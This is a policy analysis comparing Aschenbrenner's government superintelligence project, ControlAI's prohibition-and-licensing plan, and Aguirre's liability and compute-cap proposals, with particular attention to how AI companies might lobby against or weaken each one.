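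Aschenbrenner opposes a general pause, so by his standards the project has not gone wrong if nobody can impose a halt lasting years. But he wants the government to be able to order short delays.

### Who would order a delay

Aschenbrenner's main hope for safety is a lead over China large enough for the United States to slow down without falling behind. He thinks a six-month delay might be necessary in the middle of the intelligence explosion to make sure the next models stay under control. That delay would leave the United States 18 months ahead if it started with a two-year lead, but four months behind if it started with a two-month lead.

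Aschenbrenner says that approving a new generation of superintelligence should be as serious a decision as launching a military operation, but admits that hardly anyone has worked out the chain of command. Under the contractor model, the president or a presidential appointee would presumably make the final decision. That person would have to rely on evidence from the project's own researchers, a difficulty the joint oversight committee in AI 2027 also faces.

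The companies would be the obvious objectors. As an invented example, suppose they own a trillion-dollar cluster of chips that loses its value evenly over five years, or $100 billion every six months. Aschenbrenner would switch many of the chips to safety research, so they wouldn't stand idle, but the owners would get no new model for that money.

Military and intelligence officials would also object to restraint. Situational Awareness describes a scenario in which the government is considering a three-month delay because some safety measurements look ambiguous, when reports arrive that China has stolen the model and is racing ahead. Members of Congress with data centres and power plants in their districts would worry about jobs.

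Giving up six months would also mean giving up a lot of progress. Aschenbrenner expects algorithms to improve about 100,000-fold during a year of intelligence explosion, which at a steady rate is roughly 300-fold in half a year. An official would have to forgo that gain because of a worrying but unclear test result, in a project meant to reach superintelligence first.

The Manhattan Project is not an encouraging precedent. Fear of a German bomb had driven it, but by late 1944 Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near having one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but almost everyone else kept working on it.

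A single government project would, however, make a delay easier to impose. If several private companies are racing, all of them must agree to a delay, and each will suspect the others of cheating. A government in charge of a single project could stop every leading American developer with one order. Aschenbrenner is right that this is an advantage, and a large one if the government is willing to use it. Rivalry between companies would no longer be a reason not to stop, but the project would give the government more reasons of its own to continue.

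### What Boeing and Lockheed suggest about leverage

The defence industry shows how much a government can come to depend on its contractors. After the Cold War, William Perry, then deputy secretary of defense, warned the industry to expect permanently lower military spending. Two decades of mergers reduced more than 75 companies to five, which together receive about a third of the Defense Department's annual contract obligations, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). Aschenbrenner's project would go further by combining the leading AI labs into one.

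The government's financial leverage over AI companies is still small. In *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors*, Dubach puts the government's share of revenue at 92.5% for Lockheed Martin and 35.8% for Boeing, but only 5% for OpenAI and 2% for Anthropic. OpenAI would keep 95% of its revenue if it lost all its government contracts, so a threat to cancel them would put little pressure on it.

With trillions of dollars from Congress, the merged company might come to depend on public money as heavily as Lockheed does, and the government could then hurt it badly by withholding payment. But the company would also fight hard against any pause in the programme, and the government would have no second supplier.

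### Objections to a US superintelligence project

Some critics doubt that the takeover will happen at all. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* accepts Aschenbrenner's premises as believable, including the premise that AI will be essential to military competition, but disputes that a government takeover follows from them. It doesn't necessarily follow, because a government can also buy a technology it needs. Aschenbrenner would answer that buying AI from companies doesn't stop spies from stealing it or settle who commands it.

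Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang object to such a project on strategic grounds in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that if the United States tried to build a weapon that could dominate China, China would probably sabotage the project, whose giant data centres would be impossible to hide.

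Aschenbrenner anticipated some of the threat of sabotage. He wants the government to defend data centres against it and expects strong incentives for a first strike. But he thinks a treaty between equals would be too unstable, because either side could break it and win within months. He would offer China a deal only once the United States was clearly going to win. He therefore disagrees with Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang mostly about whether the United States could get that far ahead before China reacted. If they are right, the United States may never have a two-year lead to use. However, the threat of sabotage would restrain Washington even if the government and the companies fully agreed, something no domestic regulator could do.

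In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre objects to any merging of companies and governments because it would concentrate power. Aschenbrenner replies to this kind of worry that the alternative is worse. He writes that the US military could already seize power if it wanted to, but that courts, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders have prevented this for centuries. The special governance structures of AI labs, he argues, "collapsed the first time they were tested". This is a reasonable answer to the fear of a coup, but it is less convincing about recklessness, since a president and a contractor who agree to skip a safety delay might not be breaking any law.

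### The forecast and events up to late 2026

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, soon recommended a government project, a "Manhattan Project for AGI", as *America's Superintelligence Project* recounts. Congress has not set one up.

In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach compared the essays with events up to 21 May 2026. Most of the predictions about technology and infrastructure were on track, had gained support or had come true, but most of the political ones had not. The labs had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions, democracies had not formed a coordinated coalition, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act to start a project. Dubach calls this verdict provisional because some of the deadlines fall in 2027 or later.

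So far the government has mostly bought AI or formed partnerships. The US military has contracted Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX to supply AI for classified systems, according to OffSeq's *US Military Reaches Deals With 7 Tech Companies*. The Decoder reports that OpenAI has limited its part in a $100 million Pentagon competition to develop drone swarms to voice control, while xAI works on the whole project. *AI Forge*, a programme run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, brings AI companies and universities together. These arrangements resemble defence contracting, as Aschenbrenner predicted, but the companies remain separate and can negotiate what they will do.

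The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the closest thing yet to a test of how voluntary cooperation is. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned during the dispute that he could invoke the Defense Production Act. The dispute was about terms of use, not a merger, but it suggests that Aschenbrenner was right to put "voluntarily" in quotation marks. It also shows an advantage of having several suppliers, since the Pentagon could break with Anthropic partly because it had other companies to turn to. After a merger, it would have had none.

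### Aschenbrenner's investment fund

Aschenbrenner has since become a large investor in the industry. The essays already mention a big bet on Nvidia, made with borrowed money in early 2023. His investment firm existed by the month the essays appeared, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024).

Aschenbrenner's hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness, managed more than $20 billion before July 2026. Losses on AI-related shares then forced it to sell most of its publicly traded investments to the financial firm Citadel at a discount, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*, which draws on a Financial Times report. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value* that the fund had made a new $400 million bet by early August. The fund also bought a substantial portfolio of AI-related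 shares and options before the market fell in October (Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff*).

In November 2026 the fund managed more than $10 billion, mostly in private investments, including a stake in Anthropic worth an estimated $5 billion. Anthropic is preparing to go public at a target valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Aschenbrenner has discussed borrowing to invest again and may raise more money in 2027.

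This makes him one of the investors whom a merger of the labs would affect, though it doesn't show why he wrote the essays. Situational Awareness doesn't specify what shareholders would receive for giving up control.

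## A Narrow Path: prohibition first, with regulators meant to stand apart from industry

Andrea Miotti and colleagues at ControlAI want governments to forbid superintelligence, which Leopold Aschenbrenner wants the US government to build before China does. In *A Narrow Path*, they take the risk of human extinction from AI as given and ask what would remove it for at least 20 years. They did not limit their proposals to what a legislature might pass, and the measures would cost AI companies far more than the state laws in California, New York and Illinois.

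### What the first phase would cost companies

Nearly everything companies would fight is in Phase 0, "Safety". National legislatures would ban superintelligence and three kinds of AI that could lead to it, require licences for large-scale AI work, and set up a regulator to enforce these rules. ControlAI later condensed the measures into briefs for lawmakers. The US and general versions, both titled *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, contain the same seven rules. The briefs don't include cost estimates, so the right-hand column of the table is an inference.

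| Rule | Main demand | Likely cost to companies |
|---|---|---|
| No superintelligent AI | AI must not surpass human intelligence in general tasks | Some leading labs give up their stated goal |
| No AIs improving AIs | AI must not improve or develop other AI | Labs lose a fast research tool |
| No environmental breakout | AI must not access outside systems in ways the regulator considers unsafe, even with permission | Limits on AI agents that operate other software |
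| No unbounded AI | Every model needs a safety case, a robust argument that it won't use dangerous capabilities | Delay, and some models never released |
| Training licence | Above 10^25 FLOP, developers submit risk plans and shutdown procedures | Delay, and the risk of refusal |
| Compute licence | Data centres above 10^17 FLOP per second track their hardware and identify customers | Paperwork, and less privacy for customers |
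| Application licence | Developers who build on a licensed model seek approval for their applications | Delay for upgrades that add capabilities |

The ban on superintelligence would take away future profits, but the breakout rule could affect products companies already sell, such as AI agents, which are useful mainly because they can operate other software.

The compute licence would affect the most organisations. Its threshold is 10^17 operations per second, which about 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips can perform, so many universities and small cloud firms would need a licence. Setting the threshold this low makes sense because a data centre just below it would need 10^8 seconds, a little over three years, to perform the 10^25 operations that trigger a training licence, so nobody could quickly train a large model in a single unlicensed building. But the low threshold gives many organisations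 that have no interest in superintelligence a reason to oppose the bill.

In Phase 1, "Stability", governments would create international institutions to keep rivalry between states from undoing these limits, including GUARD, a joint research project. For companies, the main change would be that they could no longer escape the limits by moving abroad. Phase 2, "Flourishing", consists mostly of research into measuring intelligence and building AI that is safe by design, which companies would have little reason to resist.

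### Independence from ministers and from companies

The regulators proposed in *A Narrow Path* could stop a training run, permanently revoke a licence, remove whole teams and prosecute individuals. In extreme cases, they could dissolve a company and auction its assets. The paper also calls for them to have "adequate independence from political decision-making", but a regulator independent of politicians could still depend on companies for money, staff and information.

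The US brief gives the most detail on how the regulator would work. The president would nominate commissioners, subject to Senate confirmation. They would serve staggered terms and be split roughly evenly between the two parties. An AI Security Board would set the licensing thresholds and could order dangerous models shut down, and a scientific group drawn from universities such as MIT and Stanford would advise it. The regulator would also build its own capacity to assess threats, which should make it less reliant on what companies tell it.

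Other provisions would bring the companies closer to the regulator. The board would consult the industry, the intelligence agencies and the Defense Department. ControlAI also suggests that fees from regulated companies could fund the agency, and calls the similar arrangement at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a "proven approach to industry partnership". The FDA negotiates the terms of its main fee programmes with drug makers every five years, which gives them a regular opportunity to ask for faster reviews. An AI regulator that depended on licence fees would also lose income whenever it refused a licence.

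Neither ControlAI brief mentions lobbying, regulatory capture or staff moving between the regulator and the industry. The general brief includes tough penalties, including deleting a company's AI systems, but doesn't say who would pay for the regulator. The British brief places an "independent" regulator under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which is also responsible for promoting the British technology industry.

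The emergency shutdown depends on the companies too. A reader of *A Narrow Path* on the forum LessWrong noted that the compute provider or developer would have to switch off its own model at great cost, and might hesitate. The reader suggested letting the regulator shut models down directly, and letting companies sue for damages if it did so needlessly. That would remove the delay, but the threat of a large damages claim might make the regulator hesitate instead.

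### Persuading lawmakers one at a time

All these protections apply only once a legislature has created the regulator. ControlAI's 2025 strategy for reaching that point, *The Direct Institutional Plan*, has two steps. Supporters first design policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it. They then inform every relevant person in the democratic process, including lawmakers, civil servants and journalists, and ask each to take a position. Countries that have acted at home would then press for a treaty.

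The theory is that governments have failed to act mainly because few decision-makers know about the danger. In its report on the campaign's first year, ControlAI (2026) argues that countries won't make the real sacrifices needed to prevent superintelligence, or stay vigilant when political and economic circumstances change, unless their leaders are convinced of the danger. This is the closest the strategy comes to answering industry opposition, since a minister who believes that superintelligence could kill everyone should be harder to sway with a warning about lost investment. But the theory also assumes that convinced lawmakers are free to act, and California's governor vetoed SB 1047 after the legislature passed it.

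The campaign has won a fair number of supporters for an organisation with fewer than 15 staff. By March 2026 it had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices. In a British pilot, more than one in three of the lawmakers it briefed supported it, and the share later rose to about one in two. By 5 May, 125 British parliamentarians had signed the campaign's statement, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. In Canada, more than 30 MPs and senators back a similar campaign, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI*.

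The share of briefed lawmakers who sign probably overstates how persuasive the message is, because those who agree to a meeting are likely more open to it than those who ignore the invitation. ControlAI began by writing to every British lawmaker, and about 46 of the 650 MPs (7%) had signed by May.

More than 30,000 ordinary citizens have also used ControlAI's tools to send over 160,000 messages to British and American lawmakers. Mancur Olson's argument that large groups rarely organise is weaker when taking part takes only a few minutes. The messages seem to have less effect than the meetings, though. The same analysis, *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, attributes only about five to ten of the British signatures directly to constituents' emails.

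### Opposition that has not yet been provoked

These results show that many lawmakers will listen when nobody is pushing back. A lawmaker's signature does companies no harm, so they have had little reason to oppose it. The request was also milder than the plan, so some of the 125 who signed may not support a ban. ControlAI says in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2026) that it originally aimed to raise awareness and build a coalition, and that its briefings turned to the case for prohibition as parliamentarians came to understand the issue.

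ControlAI has since moved on to legislation. In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced its Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which would make developing superintelligence a crime and oblige the British government to seek a global ban. But it is a private member's bill, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that these very rarely become law because they lack government support and parliamentary time. Since the bill will probably fail, companies have little to gain from fighting it.

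The same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a US bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Pinsent Masons thought a US ban was unlikely to make progress because it conflicted with the plans of the Trump administration and the Republican majority in Congress. Even if Congress passed the bill, the president could veto it.

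The main test will come when a ban looks likely to pass. Leading the Future spent money campaigning against Alex Bores after he co-wrote a much milder law. British lawmakers have less to fear from such spending, because British law limits what candidates, parties and outside groups can spend on elections. But threats to move investment abroad would work as well there as anywhere.

### What ControlAI and The Compendium say about company tactics

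The Direct Institutional Plan doesn't mention lobbying, but ControlAI knows about it. Miotti also wrote a longer text about extinction risk, *The Compendium* (2024), with Leahy, Alfour and others. *The Compendium* says ideologically motivated companies are driving the race to build smarter-than-human AI, with large technology companies backing it and governments now joining.

ControlAI's *The Race to AGI* more bluntly accuses the leading AI companies of systematically undermining regulation with "classic industry tactics of fear, uncertainty, and doubt". It says they stoke geopolitical tension, change their positions to sow doubt, take over regulatory efforts under the cover of self-regulation, and undermine research that might slow them down.

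Other researchers have found some of the same tactics. Birhane and colleagues list "national interest" among the arguments most often used to justify capture, and Wei and colleagues interviewed policy experts who had heard companies invoke a race with China. ControlAI goes further by claiming that companies use these tactics because they want to reach AGI without obstacles. A company could make the China argument sincerely, and the argument alone isn't enough to tell whether it does.

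ControlAI recognises industry opposition as a serious problem, but its published strategy contains no specific measures against it. Its staff may think that conviction is the best defence, or that a handout for volunteers is the wrong place to discuss opponents. Either way, a supporter who follows the two steps has no instructions for what to do if a lawmaker calls to withdraw a signature.

### How companies could weaken the licence

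If Congress took up the training licence with its threshold of 10^25 FLOP, lobbyists could easily propose 10^26 instead, because California's SB 53 already uses that figure. GPT-4, released in 2023, took an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and Meta's largest Llama 3 model took about 4 × 10^25 a year later. Both would have needed a licence under the original threshold, but the higher one would exempt them. Supporters of the bill would find it hard to call 10^26 reckless when California has already adopted it.

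Companies could also leave the licensing threshold alone and wait for algorithms to improve. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every year, then after three years a training run of 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP will produce what once took 10^25, and it won't need a licence. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that many laws assume AI improves through ever larger training runs, while companies have turned to models that use more computation for reasoning when someone runs them. A training threshold doesn't count that computation. After hearing from the industry, ControlAI's proposed board could lower the threshold to keep up, but it could also raise it.

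Exemptions would be just as useful to companies. Under the application licence, the regulator would automatically approve submissions that are similar to existing ones and bring no "significant capability upgrades". A company that got the rules to set a high bar for "significant" could release a series of small improvements without review. Disputes over such definitions can last for years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, the definition of a reportable "critical" incident is still not settled.

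Delay normally favours the companies, since they can keep training until the regulator is ready. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would reverse this. According to Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, it would pause advanced AI development until the new regulator is running and has clear rules. Every month of delay would then cost the companies money, so they would want the regulator running quickly. They might also press the government to declare it ready before it had enough engineers.

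### A regulator or a president on the companies' side

Even if the licence passes intact, the regulator has to judge risk plans and safety cases, and the companies hold the best evidence on both. Scientists haven't yet agreed on tests for some of the most important dangers, including loss of control. The Institute for Security and Technology criticises another proposed framework for leaving a US government body to develop such tests later, together with the companies it would be assessing. ControlAI's regulator would have the same problem unless it could hire people able to design tests independently. Its broad powers wouldn't help if officials sincerely accepted a bad safety case, because they would see no reason to use them.

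Chinese officials in Hebei and Shandong protected local industry by under-reporting emissions and disabling air monitors until the central government sent its own inspectors. Outside inspectors could also check AI regulators, and the international bodies of Phase 1 might provide them. But Phase 1 comes after the national regulators have started work, so they would have no outside check for the first years. Formal independence would also mean less in China than in the United States, since Chinese regulators operate within a system led by the Communist Party. Technical competence and inspections that others can verify are more realistic aims there.

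The domestic part of the plan leaves few checks on the companies if the US president shares their aims. The president would nominate the commissioners and choose their chairman. The balance between the parties is supposed to prevent one-sided control, but in March 2025 President Trump fired both Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, which has a similar structure.

Other countries would then matter most. ControlAI hopes for a coalition of states that treats superintelligence as a threat to national security and uses inspections and sanctions against it. A British or Canadian ban would do little to stop an American training run. Countries that supply the chip industry have more leverage, above all Taiwan, with its chip factories, and the Netherlands, where ASML makes the machines those factories use. Japan, another important supplier, belongs to the G7, where ControlAI plans to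 expand, but Taiwan and the Netherlands do not.

### Flat bans and graded rules

A complete ban on superintelligence looks harder to weaken through negotiation than a licensing requirement, because it has no threshold to raise. A legislator can move a licensing threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 and call it a technical adjustment, but anyone who proposes an exception to the ban will have to explain why some superintelligence should be allowed.

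Much of the bargaining would be about definitions, which already differ between proposals. ControlAI's brief would ban AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks. Sanders and Casar would ban AI that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, which might include models already on sale. Sobel's bill covers systems that could seriously damage national security because they can displace or neutralise human authorities. A company could build an extremely capable model and argue that the model would never do so. In *The Direct Institutional Plan*, ControlAI refers to banning the "deliberate" development of superintelligence, and a company could answer that it had only meant to build AI that programs better.

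The ban on AIs improving other AIs has a similar difficulty. In the online discussion of *A Narrow Path*, one critic argued that the rule would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to be useful. Companies already use AI to write code for their next models. A strict ban would stop this ordinary work, and a version that allowed coding assistants would have to replace the flat rule with a limit on how much AI can help.

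The little evidence available suggests that legislatures and governors tend to remove prohibitions entirely rather than weaken them. New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 1047 both included a ban on releasing risky models. Neither ban survived, while both states ended up with reporting rules. These are only two cases, though, and both bans depended on the vague word "unreasonable".

A flat ban is still worth having because it makes a company easier to challenge. Critics can point to the company's own description of its goal if the law says that nobody may build superintelligence, whereas if a regulator must approve any run with an adequate safety case, they have to show that the case was bad. But officials can't wait for a superintelligence to appear before they enforce the ban. In practice they would rely on the licences and on the rules about dangerous precursors, and companies that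 had lost the public fight over the ban could still win disputes over those.

### Asking for the full measure

ControlAI asks for prohibition because it believes weaker measures would not solve the problem. If superintelligence could cause extinction, requiring developers to publish safety documents while they build it leaves the main danger in place. In its *2025 AI Action Plan Comments* (2025), ControlAI told the US government that no person, company or government should build superintelligence, which also rules out a state project like Aschenbrenner's. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

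There is also a tactical argument for seeking prohibition first. A campaign that opens with a ban might still end up with licences when companies object, while one that opens with reporting rules has nothing left to concede. Proposing a ban also shows which lawmakers would support it. But a failed push for a ban may leave nothing in place, whereas a modest law at least creates an office that a later legislature can strengthen.

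Anthony Aguirre thinks *A Narrow Path* needs more political will than his own ambitious plan, *Keep the Future Human*, and the first steps of the two plans show why. In Aguirre's worked example, the US executive branch starts by asking companies to stop any new training run above 10^27 FLOP, on grounds of national security. That threshold is 100 times the level at which ControlAI would require a licence, so it would affect fewer companies at first. The request also needs only a willing president, while ControlAI needs majorities in both houses of Congress. However, the next president could withdraw the request just as easily.

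## Keep the Future Human: opposition named, and liability offered as the faster route

Anthony Aguirre is blunter about industry opposition than Leopold Aschenbrenner or ControlAI's published strategy. *Keep the Future Human* treats this opposition as one reason regulation will be slow, and proposes that governments start by making developers liable for the harm their most dangerous systems cause, which Aguirre thinks can be done sooner.

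### Fighting "tooth-and-nail"

Aguirre writes that AI corporations already fight "tooth-and-nail" against any substantial regulation, and that enforceable rules are "sure to be opposed by industry". He says companies profess support for reasonable regulation but "nearly always seem to oppose any particular regulation", citing California's SB 1047. They also use rivalry with China "as a shield against any constraint". He cites Meta, which argued both that America must secure its technological lead and that Meta should release its most powerful models openly, which would give them to America's rivals. He also describes today's governing institutions as "often captured by special interests".

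One bill, SB 1047, is weak evidence for "nearly always". Anthropic eventually decided that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, and Aguirre says that most companies opposed it "publicly or privately", but outsiders can check only the public opposition. The point about China is better supported, since the policy experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed had heard the same argument many times.

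Several of these remarks are in footnotes, and Aguirre has no separate plan for defeating a lobbying campaign. He responds instead by ordering the measures so that liability and court orders come first, while governments work on licensing, and limits on computing power serve as a backstop.

### Who pays when an AI agent does harm

The liability rules target systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, which together define full AGI for Aguirre. Suppose a company called Marlow sells an AI agent that answers clients' email, writes their software and pays their invoices without asking for approval. A cloud company, Brightwater, hosts the agent. Forged messages then trick the agent into sending $2 billion of clients' money to criminals.

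Under ordinary fault-based liability, the clients must prove that Marlow failed to take reasonable care. That is difficult when even Marlow's engineers can't explain why the network did what it did. Under strict liability, the clients only have to prove that the agent caused the loss. American courts apply this standard to activities they consider "abnormally dangerous", such as blasting, and Aguirre wants legislators to put full AGI in the same category.

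Liability would also be joint and several, so the clients could claim the whole sum from any responsible company. If Marlow has only $500 million, Brightwater must pay the other $1.5 billion and then try to recover it from Marlow. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and the worst cases would be crimes. Aguirre thinks this personal risk matters because lawsuits take years and tend to end in sums that hardly affect such large companies.

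A safe harbour is a condition under which the law treats a company more mildly. Here it would return the company to fault-based liability. Aguirre lists five:

- The model stays below a compute threshold at least ten times lower than the caps.
- It is weak, meaning roughly that it performs below expert level at its intended tasks.
- It is narrow, with a fixed and quite limited set of tasks.
- It is passive, meaning that it can do very little without a person directly involved, even after modest modification.
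- Its developer can guarantee that it is safe, secure and controllable.

A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, so its maker would not face the stricter rules. Aguirre hopes that companies will build systems like this and hold off on full AGI until they can make it trustworthy.

### Court orders, licences and caps

Damages come only after the harm, and no company can compensate anyone for human extinction. Aguirre therefore wants the same law to let judges issue injunctions to stop the training or running of models that endanger the public. He doesn't specify who could request one. This matters if the president sides with the companies, because the president could keep federal lawyers from applying but could not stop a state attorney general.

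*Keep the Future Human* also concedes that "liability is not the right mechanism for preventing large-scale risk". In the longer run, a regulator would license AI systems in five tiers, with requirements that depend on how many of the three properties a system has.

| Tier | Systems | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly an approved safety case |
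| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approved safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing limited risk, plus features such as a kill switch that nobody can remove |
| RT-4 | Above either compute cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The caps are 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP per second for operation. By Aguirre's rule of thumb, about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running together would reach the operation cap. A model like GPT-4 needs at most about 10^16 FLOP per second to write at human speed, so the cap would still allow 10,000 such models to work together as one system.

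The tiers cover more products now than when Aguirre wrote. He counted GPT-4 as strong in generality and OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from early 2025, as strong in intelligence, but AI agents were still unreliable. The agents that leading companies sell in late 2026 are probably strong in all three properties. Strict liability would therefore apply to products that already earn money, and companies fight harder to protect those than products they haven't built yet.

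### Whether liability would come sooner

Aguirre argues that developers are already liable for damage they cause, so legislators would only have to clarify and raise the standard, and could do so before detailed technical rules exist. By contrast, he counts about three and a half years between the proposal of the EU's AI Act and its entry into force.

*Keep the Future Human* proposes clarifying liability through legislation, so the bill would face the same legislature and lobbyists as a licensing bill. It might still pass sooner, because it can be short and needs no new agency or budget. It would also have an organised ally in American trial lawyers, who earn fees from liability lawsuits and lobby for the right to bring them, whereas Mancur Olson's theory predicts that nobody with much at stake would speak for the public.

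Europe's experience with AI liability law is mixed. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive that would have made it easier for victims to prove fault. Technology companies opposed it, though it was far milder than strict liability, and in February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw it because it saw no prospect of agreement. Aguirre's essay appeared three weeks later. A companion proposal, which extended the existing strict liability for defective products to software, became law in about two years, faster than the AI Act. But it covers only products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, more than four years after the Commission proposed it.

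In the United States, industries that feared ruinous lawsuits have persuaded Congress to protect them. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped what nuclear operators would owe after an accident, because private firms were unwilling to build reactors without a limit. In 2005, after several cities had sued gun makers, Congress shielded the industry from most such suits. AI developers could win similar protection. In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced a bill to protect them from some lawsuits if they published technical information about their models. That September, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced a bill to make suing AI developers easier.

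Liability is also harder for companies to undermine than licensing, an advantage that Aguirre doesn't discuss and that may matter more than speed. Injured people bring the cases, and judges and juries decide them, so a company gains nothing by hiring the regulator's staff. Courts developed strict liability for dangerous activities, and a state court could in principle extend it to AI agents without a new law. Megan Garcia brought the country's first lawsuit against an AI chatbot company after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, according to Hardin (2026), in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*. She did not have to wait for Congress or a president to act, and such cases could continue even if the government sided with the companies, unless Congress preempted them. In most cases, though, liability takes effect only after someone has been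 hurt.

The compute caps, by contrast, would start with the president asking companies to pause runs above the limit. In Aguirre's example, US officials also tell other countries that the US may lift the pause unless they take similar steps. This condition puts pressure on foreign governments, but it also gives American companies a way out, since they only have to argue that China is still training, the same argument he calls a shield. Within about a year, an executive order or an existing agency would require companies to register runs above 10^25 FLOP. His precedent for registration is President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump had already rescinded when the essay came out.

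### Where Marlow would lobby

Marlow, the invented company, trained its agent with 6 × 10^26 FLOP. That is within the cap of 10^27 but too much for the small-model safe harbour, which could be set no higher than 10^26. While Congress debates the liability bill, Marlow asks it to set the safe harbour threshold at 10^27. Brightwater, which would have to pay for Marlow's mistakes under joint liability, asks Congress to exempt companies that only host models. Joint liability thus gives cloud companies, which have plenty of money for lobbying, a reason to lobby too. If they lost, it would also give them a reason to inspect their customers' models carefully, which is one of the aims of joint liability.

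Suppose Congress passes the bill unchanged. Under Aguirre's plan, company consortia working with NGOs and government agencies would still have to decide what "weak", "narrow" and "passive" mean in practice. Marlow's engineers, who know more about agents than anyone else involved, propose that an agent should count as passive if a person approves its actions. They then add a button that lets a client approve a whole day's payments at once. This would be captured implementation, because the law would remain in force but no longer cover the product it was written for. The words "even after modest modification" would prevent this if the consortium kept them.

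Marlow then writes the safety case, and either an agency or an auditor credentialed by an agency approves it. If Marlow may choose and pay its auditor, a strict auditor will lose business to a lenient one.

Aguirre expects the safe harbours to turn into lighter regulation once licensing begins, so a win at either of these stages would help Marlow twice. If it got its agent classed as passive, it would escape strict liability at first and the RT-3 requirements later.

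### The training cap 21 months on

When Aguirre proposed the cap of 10^27 FLOP, it was higher than any existing model's training compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training compute, estimates that the first model above 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. It projected from past trends that there would be about 30 such models by the start of 2027. It is uncertain whether any model has passed 10^27 FLOP, because developers rarely publish their training compute. The RAND Forecasting Initiative has asked its forecasters whether anyone will reach that level before June 2027. A training run of that size would need at least 200,000 specialised chips (GPUs), according to an Epoch AI researcher quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

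The cap would restrict at least one leading company very little today. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in early December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology outlet. Some of these models advanced the frontier, and even a cap ten times lower than the proposed one would have allowed most of that year's models. A participant in the online discussion at *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) guesses that Anthropic's next larger model, due to begin training in January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. If so, Anthropic would have to shrink that run by a third to stay under the cap.

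Companies have less reason to fight a cap that costs them little, and a president could announce one without taking any product off the market. But such a cap would also restrain very little, a problem Aguirre foresaw. He cites research on image recognition in which the compute needed for a given result fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If language models improved at the same rate, the requirement would have fallen about fivefold in the 21 months since his essay, and a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP would now achieve what took 10^27 then. In his example, an international agency can lower the limit to keep up. Each reduction would give companies another decision to fight and would affect more of them than the last.

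The method of counting is also open to dispute. Some models learn partly from a larger model's output, a technique called distillation, and Aguirre would add the larger model's training to their total. He would leave out discarded trial models. His method might give some Claude models a larger total than McCandlish's figure suggests. A company close to the cap would want the regulator to count only the final training run.

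### Chip makers as enforcers

Aguirre proposes using AI chips to help enforce the caps. A chip could stop working unless it regularly received permission, in the form of a signed digital message, from what he calls a "governor". It could also be limited to connecting with chips on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster. A government would need the cooperation of only a handful of companies, chiefly ASML, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and chip designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Google. Most of the world's AI computing power is also in the United States. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the US share of the compute delivered since 2022 at 72%, and China's at about 10%.

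However, the plan would give a great deal of responsibility to these companies, which the government can't easily replace. By default, the governor would be the company that sold the chips. In the first stages it would also report the computation on its hardware to the government, so officials would rely on Nvidia for information about its best customers. Aguirre mentions that chips could require messages from several governors, so that no single company could approve a run alone. Later in his example, chips also report directly to an international agency. Both measures would make it harder for a chip maker to cover for a customer, but the first is only an option and the second has to wait for a treaty.

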